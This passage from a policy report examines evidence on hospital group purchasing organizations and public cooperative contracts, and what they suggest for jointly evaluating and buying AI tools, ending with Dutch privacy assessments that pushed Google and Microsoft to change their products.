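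For example, a hospital that expects to use 10,000 syringes of one type could buy about 1,000 of them from another company, enough for a trial on one ward, and keep its rebate. If the nurses preferred the other syringe and the hospital switched completely, it would lose the rebate on syringes and might also lose its rebates on everything else in the bundle.

### Whether members paid less

In its 2002 pilot study, GAO collected the prices 18 hospitals in one metropolitan area paid for pacemakers and for safety needles, which are designed to protect staff from accidental pricks. It compared the median price under GPO contracts with the median price hospitals negotiated themselves. A Senate subcommittee requested the study, so neither the GPOs nor the manufacturers paid for it.

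The GPO price was often higher. It was 1 to 5 percent higher for all six needle models that GAO could compare, and it was also higher for more than three-fifths of the 41 pacemaker models. Prices for pacemakers varied widely, with GPO contracts costing anywhere from 26 percent less to 39 percent more. Small hospitals did best out of the GPOs:

| Hospitals buying pacemakers | Hospitals in the study | How often the GPO contract was cheaper |
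|---|---|---|
| Under 200 beds | 4 | Always |
| 200 to 499 beds | 11 | For 40% of models |
| 500 beds or more | 3 | Rarely |

This is encouraging for small buyers, but the small hospitals saved only 1 to 6 percent.

Bigger GPOs did not reliably get better prices either. GPOs whose members bought more than $6 billion a year through their contracts got better prices than smaller ones on 18 of 19 types of needle, but on only 5 of 18 pacemakers. One plausible reason is that a hospital can tell its staff which needle to use, while cardiologists often insist on a particular pacemaker. A manufacturer has little reason to give even a large group a discount if it expects doctors to order its product anyway.

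GAO called the study exploratory, and some of its comparisons rest on two or three hospitals. The prices also leave out rebates and any fees that the GPOs passed back to their members. More fundamentally, almost all the hospitals belonged to a GPO. A hospital that negotiated for itself could fall back on the GPO price, so it would normally sign its own contract only if it got a better deal. The study therefore shows that hospitals can often beat a GPO's price, but not that they would pay less if GPOs didn't exist.

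*An Empirical Analysis of Aftermarket Transactions by Hospitals* (Litan, Singer and Birkenbach, 2011) examines hospitals that tried to beat the GPO price for equipment such as scanners. They took that price to a broker called MEMdata, which invited other suppliers to undercut it and earned a percentage of whatever the hospital saved. In 8,110 of these auctions between 2001 and 2010, hospitals saved an average of 10 percent, or about $7,400 each time. Prices fell in 77 percent of the auctions. The first rival bid added about 1.7 percentage points to the saving and the second about 1.5.

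The true saving may be smaller. In about 40 percent of the auctions, the database did not record the price the hospital paid, so the researchers used the lowest rival bid. Some hospitals may have turned that bid down, perhaps because the machine was worse. Litan and colleagues also acknowledge that hospitals may have held auctions mainly when they expected to save money, and that comparing prices leaves out service agreements and guarantees.

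They suggest that GPOs may get worse prices because vendors pay them a percentage of sales. In an article written in reply, Johnston and Rooney offer two other explanations. The auction starts from a price the GPO has already negotiated, so it benefits from the GPO's work. And a hospital about to buy one scanner offers the vendor a sure sale, while a GPO negotiates for many hospitals that might not order.

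Johnston and Rooney also object, correctly, that the study ignored the fees that GPOs return to their members. But they put the average fee at between 1.22 and 2.25 percent of purchases, so even a full refund would account for less than a quarter of the 10 percent saving.

Almost everyone in this argument had a financial interest in it. According to Johnston and Rooney, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which had long opposed GPOs, funded an earlier version of the auction study. MEMdata, which supplied the data, sells the auctions, and its confidentiality terms prevented Johnston and Rooney from checking the figures. On the other side, Litan and colleagues note that the GPOs' trade association commissioned two studies in 2009 that found very large savings. One, based on surveys of hospital administrators, estimated them at up to $36 billion a year. In 2010 Senator Charles Grassley's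 office concluded that there was little data on how much GPOs saved.

The auction data show that one hospital with a firm order and two or three rival bidders can often get lower prices than a group with far more purchasing power. This fits the idea that a group's leverage depends more on commitment and good alternatives than on its size. The data can't show whether the fees, the second round of bidding or the certainty of a sale lowered the prices.

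A GPO can also save hospitals the work of negotiating contracts. A hospital needs tens of thousands of different items, and a small one could not negotiate separately for each. Litan and colleagues cite a theoretical model from Purdue University in which hospitals pay higher unit prices through a GPO but still spend less in total, because contracting costs them less. This benefit should be largest for small hospitals, and it doesn't require leverage over vendors.

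### What purchasing managers thought

Hospital purchasing managers were happier with GPOs than the price comparisons might suggest. Burns and Briggs, in *Hospital purchasing alliances*, compared surveys from 2004 (644 responses) and 2014 (899 responses). On a scale from 1 to 5, the managers' agreement that their GPO saved money through lower prices averaged 4.19 in 2004 and 4.14 in 2014.

The American Hospital Association funded the research. The response rate in 2014 was 23 percent. The researchers found the managers through the GPOs' membership lists, so hospitals that had stopped using GPOs were mostly missing. The managers were rating an arrangement that many of them had chosen or at least kept. Their scores are good evidence that members were satisfied but weaker evidence about prices, because a manager who doesn't know what other hospitals pay can't tell whether a discount is good.

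The managers were less enthusiastic about the parts of a GPO's work that come closest to evaluation:

| Purchasing managers' satisfaction with their GPO, from 1 to 5 | 2004 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Group purchasing and price discounts | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Clinical expertise and data for judging products | 3.46 | 3.69 |
| Technology assessment and advice | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Safety improvement initiatives | 3.57 | 3.45 |
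| Bringing innovative products to the hospital's attention | 3.64 | 3.50 |

These scores are still on the positive side of the scale, and the one for clinical expertise rose. But after a decade in which GPOs tried to offer more than discounts, members still rated the discounts highest. An existing GPO has the members, contracts and staff to take on AI evaluation quickly, but it would add to the part of its work that members rate lower.

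Hospitals also became less dependent on the national groups. The share of purchases they reported making through national GPOs fell from 71 percent in 2004 to 55 percent in 2014. Part of this drop was a move to regional and local groups affiliated with the national ones, and including those affiliates brings the 2014 figure to 62 percent. The hospitals made another 30 percent of their purchases on their own. Burns and Briggs suggest that many used the national price as a ceiling and bargained for a lower one, much as the hospitals in the auctions did.

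### Whether merged hospitals buy more cheaply

Mergers are a stricter test of whether size helps buyers, because a merged hospital system can order its hospitals to use one supplier, whereas a GPO can usually only encourage them. *Mergers and Marginal Costs* (Craig, Grennan and Swanson, 2020) used purchase records from 2009 to 2015 to compare changes in supply prices at merging American hospitals with changes at similar hospitals that did not merge. The University of Pennsylvania, a family donor and the National Science Foundation funded the study.

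Across 37 important product types, hospitals that another system took over saved an average of 1.9 percent, or $214,000 a year. The hospitals that took them over saved nothing. If the acquired and acquiring hospitals were the same size, their combined saving would be about 0.5 percent. Before the mergers, prices for the same product varied so much that two hospitals chosen at random could expect to save about 7 percent by splitting the difference whenever one paid more than the other. The combined saving from the mergers was about a fourteenth of this.

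Most of the savings came from expensive implants such as stents and artificial joints, on which the acquired hospitals paid 3.4 percent less for the same brand. They paid 5.9 percent less when the merging hospitals were close to each other, probably because someone still has to renegotiate hundreds of contracts and persuade surgeons to accept the result, which is easier when the surgeons work nearby. A shared evaluation body would face the same problem. It might do better to start with the hospitals of one state, whose managers and doctors already know each other, than to recruit nationally.

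### What shared price data did without joint buying

The hospitals in the previous section's price database offer a useful comparison because each negotiated alone. Grennan and Swanson studied 508 hospitals that bought stents between 2009 and 2014. The hospitals joined the database at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had already joined with those that had not yet joined.

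The average effect of joining was small, and the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. But where a hospital had been paying a high price for a brand, the price fell by $27 per stent. If the hospital had also been buying a lot of that brand, the price fell by $71, or about 4 percent of the average price of $1,615. A hospital that bought 500 of these stents a year would have saved about $35,000.

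The data could have helped negotiators learn how low a supplier would go, or made them try harder because their managers could now see how they compared. Grennan and Swanson tested these explanations by looking at new brands of stent. When a brand first came out, the database had no prices for it, but negotiators knew their managers would soon be able to compare results. If fear of a bad comparison were the main cause of the savings, members should have paid less for new brands immediately. The evidence for this was weak, and the savings seem to have come mainly from seeing other hospitals' prices.

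The hospitals that bought the most stents, about 188 a month, paid only 7 percent less than those that bought about seven a month. Some hospitals saved nearly as much by looking up price information. The comparison is rough because high-volume hospitals differ in other ways, but it suggests that small buyers should share information before they try to build a large buying group.

Price information does little for a hospital that already pays an average price, and it can't by itself reveal a better deal than anyone has yet obtained. A hospital also has to act on the information. Prices fell partly because hospitals renegotiated more often, and a small hospital that buys seven stents a month has less to gain from reopening a contract. The hospitals in the database had volunteered to join and were larger than average.

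Sellers can prevent this kind of sharing if buyers agree to it. According to a government report cited by Johnston and Rooney, device manufacturers had put clauses in their contracts forbidding hospitals to reveal prices. Johnston and Rooney wanted Congress to ban these clauses. The researchers they were criticizing would probably have agreed, because auctions and GPOs both work better when buyers know the market price.

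### Whether the groups shut out better products

When a group steers its members toward one supplier, it makes it harder for others to sell to them. In the late 1990s Thomas Shaw's company, Retractable Technologies, sold a syringe with a spring that pulls the needle back after the injection, so it can't prick a nurse or be used again. Shaw told the Houston Chronicle (1999) that "we can't even show our retractable safety needles in most hospitals." The company lost a contract with Novation, then the largest GPO, to the much bigger syringe maker Becton Dickinson, according to *Questioning $1 Million Fee in a Needle Deal*.

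The dispute reached the US Senate in April 2002. At the hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hospital Group Purchasing* (2003), Senator Herb Kohl said some hospitals had failed to buy safety syringes because this would have meant buying outside the GPO contract, and that nurses had caught HIV and hepatitis as a result. He objected to single-supplier contracts, discounts that required a hospital to buy as much as 90 percent of a product from one company, and extra discounts for buying several products together. Senator Mike DeWine said Premier and Novation, the two biggest GPOs, handled purchasing for over 60 percent of the country's hospitals.

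Richard Norling, the head of Premier, answered that clinicians from member hospitals chose the products, and that members could buy anything else they wanted. Premier could also add new products during a contract. It had signed a contract for a camera that patients swallow like a pill within 30 days of learning about it. In 1999 it began adding three syringes and four blood-drawing devices with safety features, all but one of them from small manufacturers. A trade newsletter's article, *Do GPOs’ cost limit safe needle device choices?*, noted that Retractable's own website listed five GPOs that offered its products, including Premier.

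Retractable sued Premier and Novation, which denied shutting it out, according to *Buying Group for Hospitals Changes Ways*. They settled in 2003. *2 Big Hospital Buying Groups Settle Lawsuit by Needle Maker* (2003) reported that the terms were confidential, but that Retractable said they included cash and provisions to make it easier to sell its needles in thousands of hospitals. That Retractable bargained for easier access suggests that it didn't already have it, though the settlement doesn't prove that the GPOs broke the law.

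GAO's data fit the complaint but don't prove it. In its study, small manufacturers made only 1 of the 121 pacemaker models that hospitals bought and 22 of the 196 needle models. Only one hospital had bought from a small manufacturer through a GPO contract. GAO could not tell whether the contracts caused this or hospitals simply preferred the big companies. It also found that 71 percent of hospitals had bought a pacemaker outside their GPO contracts, but only 15 percent had bought a safety needle that way. Members were free to buy elsewhere in both cases, but they seem to have done so mostly when a cardiologist wanted a particular device, and much less for needles, where nurses bear most of the risk.

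Purchasing managers generally disagreed that their GPO had blocked access to innovative devices. In Burns and Briggs' surveys, their average answer was 2.29 out of 5 in 2004 and 2.40 in 2014, a small but statistically significant rise. This is evidence against widespread blocking, but managers may not know about good products that makers never got to show their hospital.

Endure Industries, which sells medical tape, sued Vizient in 2020 after Vizient rejected its bid in favor of 3M's. In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against Endure because Endure had defined the market too narrowly, leaving out the supplies that hospitals buy without a GPO. The court did not decide whether Vizient's rebates unfairly shut out competitors, so that legal question is still open. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Review Medical Tape Antitrust Case*.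 The industry has also become more concentrated, going from twelve national GPOs in 1997 to three today.

Official inquiries have not settled the matter either. Senators held another hearing in 2004, and in 2005 some GPOs launched a voluntary code of conduct. On February 14, 2024, the FTC (2024) and the Department of Health and Human Services asked for information on whether GPOs and drug wholesalers were contributing to shortages of generic drugs. The public had 60 days to comment, according to the American Hospital Association's *FTC, HHS seek comment on generic drug shortages and competition* (2024). The agencies do not appear to have published any findings since.

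One worry behind such inquiries is that a powerful group could push the price of an old drug so low that most manufacturers stop making it, leaving hospitals with no substitute if the last factory has a problem. A shared body for AI could create a similar risk by approving a single vendor. If its members all bought the same note-taking tool and rival companies gave up on small hospitals, the body would have no alternative to recommend if the tool got worse. Approving at least two products would protect against this, even if one scored slightly lower.

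### What carries over to AI

The GPO tender process would work well for an evaluation body. A GPO already gathers clinicians to set requirements before it asks for bids, and an evaluation body could use this stage to demand test results and a right to retest. It should make the most important requirements pass-or-fail. If a tender gives 50 points for price and 10 for accuracy, a tool that loses 8 accuracy points for leaving out allergies could still win by gaining 9 points for its lower price. A minimum accuracy score would rule it out before anyone compared prices.

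Commitment works differently for AI. A hospital can buy 85 percent of its syringes from one company and the rest from another, but it will rarely want its doctors to use two note-taking tools. As with a scanner, the vendor gets either the whole order or nothing. This should help a group that is about to buy, since 40 hospitals ready to sign offer the vendor a certain sale, which GPOs often can't. It is another reason to negotiate for tests and repairs before signing.

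The stent study supports sharing contract terms more than sharing test scores. A stent is the same product at every hospital, so one hospital's price is a fair guide for the next. A promise to give 30 days' notice of a new model is also comparable across hospitals, but an error rate can vary between them, as the sepsis model's did. As with stent prices, the hospitals with the worst terms would probably gain most from seeing everyone else's.

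Even a small discount could pay for some evaluation. The 60 hospitals in the earlier example spent $3 million a year on their note-taking tool. A 3 percent discount, which is within the range that GAO found for small hospitals, would save them $90,000 a year. Checking 600 draft notes every three months takes about 400 hours a year, which would cost $60,000 at $150 an hour. The discount would cover this if the members gave the savings to the shared body.

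The GPO record offers much less evidence that a group can change how a product behaves. None of these studies measured whether a GPO had persuaded a manufacturer to redesign anything. In the closest example, Premier's safety syringes, the group chose among products already on sale. That is still valuable, because a body that moved its members from a poor AI tool to a better one would protect patients even if neither product changed. But the syringe example gives little indication of whether a vendor would spend $1.5 million on a repair because a group of hospitals asked for it.

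Copying the GPOs' discounts could even make such a request harder to enforce. Suppose a company sells a hospital both its records system and its note-taking tool, and gives 5 percent off the records system to hospitals that use both. If the records system costs $1 million a year, a hospital that drops the tool after a bad test loses a $50,000 discount, as much as the tool costs in the earlier example. A shared body should refuse such bundles or, if its members want the discount, insist on a clause that lets them drop a tool that fails its tests and keep the discount on everything else.

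## Public cooperative contracts for AI

Public agencies can buy as a group through a *cooperative contract*, which one agency puts out to bid and negotiates and others then use. NASPO ValuePoint, a program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, arranges many of these contracts for state governments. A town that orders through one gets terms it didn't have to negotiate. If those terms required vendors to show that their AI products worked, thousands of small buyers would gain some protection at almost no cost.

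States seem to buy most of their AI this way. In 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, documented 621 AI contracts across all 50 states. More than four in five of these went through NASPO ValuePoint, according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. The contracts lasted seven years on average, and their median value was about $1 million.

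The four-in-five figure is three years old, so it misses most purchases of generative AI. It also measures the share of contracts rather than of spending. If EPIC counted each state's version of a cooperative contract separately, most of the roughly 500 contracts could derive from a few original agreements. The data cover state contracts, so the share for towns and school districts may differ. But even if the true share is now only half, the terms of NASPO ValuePoint's contracts matter a great deal.

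### From solicitation to order

NASPO ValuePoint's newest software contract took effect on September 16, 2026, and runs for ten years. The contract covers programs that run in the cloud or on an agency's own computers, according to NASPO ValuePoint's summary for buyers, *Cloud and Software Solutions*. That should include most AI products that a town or school district would want.

Utah was the *lead state*, meaning it ran the competition on behalf of the others, with help from officials in Arizona, Missouri, Nevada, Washington and Wisconsin. It advertised the solicitation for 72 days, until January 15, 2025, and received 290 responses. It rejected 19 as non-responsive, which usually means a bid is incomplete or breaks the rules. The team checked the other 271 against a list of minimum requirements, then evaluated a short form, the technical part of the bid and the cost.

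A supplier needed at least 1,225 of 1,750 points, or 70 percent, to win in a category such as software delivered over the internet. The score combined price and technical quality, according to BidNet Direct, a website that lists public tenders, so a low price could make up for a mediocre technical bid as long as the bid met a separate technical minimum. Fifty-eight suppliers passed in at least one category. Utah announced the awards in October 2025 and received 30 protests.

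Each winner has a *master agreement*, which contains the common terms and a minimum discount on the supplier's catalog. A state joins by signing a *participating addendum* with the supplier, in which it can add its own terms. The state can open the addendum to every city, county and school district within its borders or limit it to state agencies. A town in a state without an addendum has to ask the state's chief procurement official for permission to sign one itself, according to the general instructions in NASPO ValuePoint's *Thomas Scientific, LLC*, a page for a laboratory supplier. The town then places its order under its own purchasing rules.

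### What the scoring can reveal about an AI product

The summary of the Utah competition mentions no stage at which anyone tried the products, and the team would have struggled to find time for one. It evaluated responses over two periods totaling roughly 90 working days, or about three responses a day. Some bids presumably failed early and left more time for the rest, but the 600-draft check described for Artesia's note-taking tool would take 100 hours for a single product.

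The technical questions may have asked suppliers how they test AI, but the answers would still be the suppliers' own accounts, with the same weaknesses as the FactSheets. A supplier does have more reason to be careful when competing for a ten-year contract.

The competition also judged suppliers, which are often not the companies that make the software. NASPO ValuePoint's award announcement covers both direct service providers and resellers. A reseller such as Carahsoft or CDW offers products from many companies, so its high score is not evidence that any particular chatbot in its catalog gives correct answers. A software company that failed to win an award, or never applied, might also be able to sell to the same buyers through a reseller that won.

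The evidence was also old by the time it was needed. Suppliers submitted their bids 20 months before the contract began, and agencies will order under it until September 2036. AI products change far too quickly for evidence that old to be reliable, as the shift in Epoch AI's results within a month suggests.

The competition probably still saves a town clerk the hard work of screening out suppliers that are insolvent, inexperienced or unable to follow instructions. But nobody seems to have tested whether the products work, so an award doesn't prove that they do.

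### How weak terms spread

A contract can require testing later even if the competition included none, but few contracts seem to do so. Kim and Kesari, who found few audit rights in the contracts they studied, also counted provisions on fairness and accountability, such as non-discrimination rules and tests for bias. These made up about 2.4 percent of all provisions, or roughly 90 across 215 contracts, so more than half of the contracts must have had none.

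Michigan's experience shows the harm this kind of gap can do. From 2013 to 2015, a computer system called MiDAS, which the state used to detect fraud in unemployment claims, wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari found no meaningful requirement for independent performance audits in the contract for MiDAS or the contract for its replacement. They put MiDAS's false-positive rate at 93 percent. If this means that 93 of every 100 accusations were wrong, as it seems to, an auditor who investigated just two accusations chosen at random would have had a 99.5 percent chance of finding a mistake. An audit clause could therefore have exposed this failure in an afternoon, whereas finding rare errors in medical notes takes hundreds of checks.

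A cooperative contract can repeat such an omission in dozens of places at once. Kim and Kesari warn that the wording of the first contract often becomes the template for every government that joins. They recognize that joint contracts save work and can increase bargaining power, so they object to the missing terms, not to buying together. A state that negotiated alone might also have left out the same provisions. But with fifty separate contracts, fifty procurement offices would have a chance to notice, whereas the users of a cooperative contract may assume that the lead state has already included every term they need.

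### What Iowa added

Iowa supplemented the lead state's work by adding a section on AI to its agreement with Unisys, a large technology services company. The section was in an addendum to the previous NASPO ValuePoint cloud contract, which ran from 2016 to 2026. That contract began six years before ChatGPT's release, so a state that wanted modern AI terms had to add them later.

Under NASPO ValuePoint's *Participating Addendum* for Iowa, Unisys needs written approval from the buyer before it uses AI in its services, and separate approval before it trains AI on the buyer's data. If Unisys uses another company's AI, it must explain what data went into that AI and how the AI's training protects privacy and prevents discrimination. Staff must check the AI's output before it becomes final, and people must be ready to take over if the AI can't do the job. Unisys must send the buyer regular reports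 on the AI's use and performance.

The addendum's terms automatically apply to every order by Iowa's state agencies and local governments. A small town that orders from Unisys therefore gets AI protections that it would have struggled to draft, let alone negotiate. This is the best evidence here that a cooperative contract can give buyers such protections as well as a discount.

However, these protections fall far short of a test. The AI section sets no maximum error rate and gives buyers no right to run their own trials. The vendor decides what counts as performance, so a report could list only the number of documents processed. The section seems to be written for contractors whose staff use AI to write code or reports. Human review works well for that, but a city can't have an employee approve every answer that a chatbot gives to residents at night.

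Explaining how another company trained its AI will also be difficult. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they had never seen the training data for the models they rented. Unisys might only be able to pass on what the model maker publishes.

Each town also has to enforce the terms alone. The addendum treats every order as a separate agreement between the vendor and that buyer, and Iowa's Department of Management accepts no responsibility for a town's losses. Every quarter, Unisys must tell the department which public bodies bought what and pay it 1 percent of sales, but its reports on AI performance go only to the individual buyer. If a tool made the same mistake in twelve towns, the state might never hear about it, even though it would know that all twelve had bought the tool.

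The addendum was due to end with the old contract on September 15, 2026. Unisys also won a place on the new contract, so Iowa could ask for the same terms again, and other states could point out that Unisys has already accepted them once. States can get this advantage just by reading each other's addenda, as hospitals did by seeing each other's stent prices.

### Contracts written especially for AI

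NASPO ValuePoint's contract covers software in general, but other cooperatives have begun to seek bids for contracts that cover only AI. On April 29, 2026, Sourcewell, a cooperative and local government unit in Minnesota, invited proposals for an AI contract that thousands of public agencies and nonprofits in the United States and Canada could use. Bidders had seven weeks to respond.

HigherGov's *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the solicitation published while bidding was open, describes three lots. The first is for products, such as AI platforms and knowledge management systems. The second is for services, including governance advice and monitoring of models in use. The third is for suppliers that provide both and take responsibility for the outcome. Bidders had to show experience in highly regulated industries and offer warranties at least as good as the industry standard.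 The summary lists no scoring criteria or required accuracy tests.

The second lot could be useful for shared evaluation. A group of school districts could use it to hire one company to monitor the tools they all use, without running their own competition. The third lot is convenient because a town would have only one company to call when something goes wrong. But that company would be monitoring its own product, so the town would still need somebody else to check the results from time to time.

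Sourcewell's contract, like NASPO ValuePoint's, is to last ten years. A long term spares everyone from repeating the competition, and it is harmless for products like office chairs. For AI, it would be reasonable only if the contract let the cooperative add testing requirements during the term or remove a product that got worse.

TXShare, the purchasing program of a council of local governments in north Texas, announced its AI contracts in July 2025, describing a "rigorously curated marketplace of highly vetted suppliers". The program received 108 bids and made 77 awards, 42 for AI products and related services and 35 for consultants. It therefore accepted 71 percent of bids, compared with 21 percent of those that Utah's team evaluated. A high rate doesn't prove that the standard was low, because weak companies may not have applied. But the announcement, a press release meant to attract buyers,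 describes no tests, and it presents the contracts as a way for agencies to avoid evaluating complex AI products themselves.

The federal government has something closer to a shared testing service. In August 2025 the General Services Administration launched USAi, a platform on which federal agencies can try several companies' models at no charge and use them for tasks such as writing code and summarizing documents. This saves each agency from arranging its own secure trial, which is work that small buyers would like to share. But the government built USAi for federal agencies, which use it to try general-purpose models. A county choosing a benefits chatbot would need to test the finished product, including the vendor's instructions to the model and the documents the chatbot searches for answers.

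### What auditors have checked

Government auditors have examined cooperative purchasing several times, focusing mostly on money and paperwork. In December 2014 Utah's legislative auditor reviewed allegations about the state's dealings with WSCA-NASPO, as NASPO's cooperative was then called. The auditor concluded that the fee vendors pay on most of the cooperative's contracts "does not appear to affect the final price of goods". NASPO ValuePoint quotes this sentence in its defense. The auditor was independent of the cooperative, but the finding concerns only prices and is now 12 years old.

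The Arizona Auditor General's *Arizona Department of Administration*, also from 2014, was more critical. It concerns a cooperative that the state runs itself, separate from NASPO. State law allowed the department to charge a fee to cover the program's costs, but the fee brought in more than that. The department used the extra money to pay for most of the state's electronic purchasing system and to pay more than half of its procurement staff. It also lacked adequate ways to ensure that vendors reported their sales and paid what they owed.

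The Arizona findings suggest that a cooperative can afford some testing. One round of the 600-draft check would cost about $15,000, which a 1 percent fee would raise from $1.5 million in sales. The findings also suggest that a cooperative will spend the fee revenue on other things unless its rules reserve it for testing. A fee that rises with vendors' sales also gives a cooperative a financial reason to keep a bad product on its list.

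The Sarasota County Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Of Contract No 2022-003 with NAPA Auto Parts* (2024) examined how the Florida county used a Sourcewell contract to buy vehicles and equipment. It followed up on a July 2021 audit that had found problems with spending limits, inappropriate purchases and missing documents. The auditors tested 30 of the 51 invoices that the county had paid under the contract in 2023 and judged all three problems solved. They did not assess the quality of the trucks or how Sourcewell had chosen the seller.

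Sarasota had a detailed contract with set discounts, but its staff failed to follow some of the rules until somebody checked. A testing clause in an AI contract would need similar checks. If nobody in a town knows that the vendor owes it a performance report every quarter, the vendor can stop sending them without anyone noticing.

### Whether one clause could protect thousands of buyers

The best argument for cooperative contracts is that they let agencies share the cost of negotiating a good clause. If 2,000 agencies each spent 20 hours trying to negotiate a right to test, at $150 an hour, they would spend $6 million in total, and many would fail. A lead state could spend 1,000 hours on the same clause for $150,000, then offer it to all 2,000. The clause could require vendors to let an independent evaluator test their products after every major update and share the results with all buyers.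 It could also let an agency cancel without penalty if the error rate rose above an agreed level.

Kim and Kesari propose that NASPO convene a group of states to write model clauses, which they think would take no more than 12 months. The group could start from IEEE 3119-2025, an international standard for buying AI. It could also borrow from the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement and follow the coalition's practice of keeping vendors off its procurement committee.

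The clause could apply only to high-risk products. San José's privacy office quickly approves products it considers low risk and saves impact assessments, FactSheets and testing for high-risk ones. A cooperative could likewise require the test for a tool that screens benefit claims but not for one that schedules meeting rooms. This should reduce vendors' objections as well as the cost.

Kim and Kesari also recommend the rule "no test, no renewal." It suits orders that a town renews every year or two, but it would not work on the master agreements in the new NASPO ValuePoint contract, which have no renewals. Unless those agreements allow changes during their term, the lead state's next natural chance to impose a test on every supplier will come when it replaces the agreements in 2036.

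The argument against relying on cooperatives is that they have little leverage over a vendor once it is on the list. Agencies don't commit to buying through the contract, and a vendor may be able to sell the same product through another cooperative if one insists on testing. Suppose a vendor sells $10 million a year through NASPO ValuePoint, and three-quarters of those customers could easily order through Sourcewell or TXShare instead. Removal from the contract would then put only $2.5 million of its sales at risk. Cooperatives funded by fees may also compete for vendors by requiring less of them.

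With 58 suppliers, a buyer can also avoid a strict one without losing the contract's convenience. If one reseller applied a strict testing clause and another did not, busy agencies might choose whichever offered the product sooner. A clause would therefore have to bind every supplier that sells AI, including resellers, and apply to a product in every catalog that lists it.

But vendors want to get onto these lists. Utah's team turned down nearly four in five of the suppliers it evaluated, and 30 protests suggest that losing was expensive. A lead state therefore has leverage before it makes its awards, and could require a test report for any high-risk AI product. It has this leverage only once a decade, so it would be better to admit suppliers for ten years but list each AI product for one year at a time, with a new test required to stay in the catalog. A vendor with an outdated test would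 lose new orders through the contract, while agencies already using the product would have time to replace it.

States can put AI terms in their addenda now, as Iowa did, without waiting for NASPO ValuePoint to adopt this. Vendors would find it harder to refuse several states that asked for identical terms than to refuse one. They might decline to sign with a small state that asked for too much, so the first requests should be easy to meet. Iowa could begin by asking vendors to send the state their AI performance reports along with the quarterly sales figures, so that other towns could learn about a fault in one town.

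## How Dutch schools and ministries got changes to Microsoft Copilot

Iowa gave its towns the right to ask a vendor about its AI. Dutch public bodies went further and got Microsoft to change how it runs Microsoft 365 Copilot. This is the clearest case so far of a shared body getting a large AI vendor to make changes. Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts text, summarizes meetings and answers questions inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. (It is a different product from Dragon Copilot, the note-taking tool at Artesia.) The assistant draws on the customer's own files and emails, so it can reach far more personal information than a chatbot on a website.

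Three organizations do this kind of work in the Netherlands. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes, and SIVON does a similar job for schools. SLM is an office in the Ministry of Justice and Security that manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

### How the assessments work

EU privacy law requires an organization to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to create high risks. The duty falls on the deployer, so even a small college that wants Copilot has to find out what Microsoft does with its users' data. Microsoft offers customers templates for this, and *"Build Your Own" M365 Copilot DPIA templates* (Sahota, 2025) presents them as a help with compliance. But a college that relies on the templates is mostly relying on Microsoft's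 account of its own product.

SURF and SLM pay consultants to examine the product. The consultants use it in test accounts, intercept the data it sends to the vendor, and compare what they see with the vendor's documentation. They also file an access request, which lets anyone in the EU ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and check whether the reply is complete. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low. SURF and SLM discuss the findings with the vendor, then publish the assessment and advise their members. Most of this work needs only an ordinary account, unlike the European banks' pooled audits, which need permission to enter a data center.

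SURF's vendor compliance team started in January 2024 with 10 employees, compared with Microsoft's 221,000, according to *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*, a conference talk by two team members (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025). The team takes on about eight assessments a year, and some last 18 months, according to *SURF Vendor Compliance*, a colleague's slides (Kruithof, 2026). If ten people each work 220 days a year, one assessment takes about 275 staff days. Split among SURF's 120 or so members, that is a little over two days each, plus the consultants' fees.

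Members also influence what the team examines. Twice a year, the team gathers suggestions from members' privacy officers and IT directors and proposes a new calendar, which SURF's board approves. Kruithof describes the result of this work as "a PDF", and the team runs webinars and writes manuals to get members to use it.

The team's promise of independent research is in some tension with its aim of producing a document that SURF, its members and the vendor all support. A vendor could use that aim to argue for gentler wording. But the vendor evidently has no veto, because SURF also promises to publish every assessment, and its first one on Copilot was very critical.

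### The Google precedent

The method is older than SURF's team. SLM agreed on an improvement plan with Microsoft before publishing a critical DPIA of Microsoft Office in November 2018, according to a central government memo, *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (Rijksoverheid, 2019). The best test of the method came when schools and universities challenged Google.

In June 2020 the consultancy Privacy Company completed a DPIA for two universities of Google's package of email, documents and classroom software, now called Workspace for Education. It identified ten high risks. One was that Google could use usage data for 17 purposes and change those purposes at any time. By March 2021, a first round of talks had dealt with only two of the ten risks, according to the consultancy's summary, *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021).

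SURF and SIVON then asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority for advice. On May 31 the authority advised the two education ministers that schools should stop using Workspace before the next school year if the problems remained. About 52 percent of primary schools and 36 percent of secondary schools used it, so many would have had to replace their software over the summer.

In August 2021, about ten weeks after the warning, the consultancy announced that Google had agreed to reduce the other eight risks. Google would use the data only on the schools' behalf and for three fixed purposes. It also promised to publish more documentation and build a tool for administrators to inspect the data it collected. The changes covered both the free and paid versions. But Google kept broad rights over data from YouTube, Maps and other extra services, so schools still had to block these services or restrict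 how pupils used them.

The earlier talks probably helped bring about this agreement, but the warning was very likely decisive. Ten weeks under a regulator's deadline dealt with eight risks, after nine months of negotiation had removed two.

The buyers then checked whether Google had kept its promises. In *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, Nas and Terra (2024) compared each promise with what Google had done in the version that SLM had negotiated for the government. They concluded that Google had removed all nine high risks in that version or reduced them to low. They work for the same consultancy that first assessed Workspace, but their report is specific enough for others to check. It lists shortcomings, including that the new inspection tool showed only the last 24 hours of data and that Google still hadn't made its legal notice permanently available to users. Nas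 and Terra also found five new problems, which Google fixed or promised to fix.

The final check came almost three years after the agreement. That is slow, but most of the American contracts and questionnaires described earlier have no such check.

### Four high risks in Copilot

SURF and SLM Rijk published their first assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2024. It ran to 213 pages and listed four high risks and seven lesser ones, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot. SLM Rijk told government IT leaders in a memo, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), that organizations could not yet use it in compliance with the law, although small, well-controlled pilots could continue.

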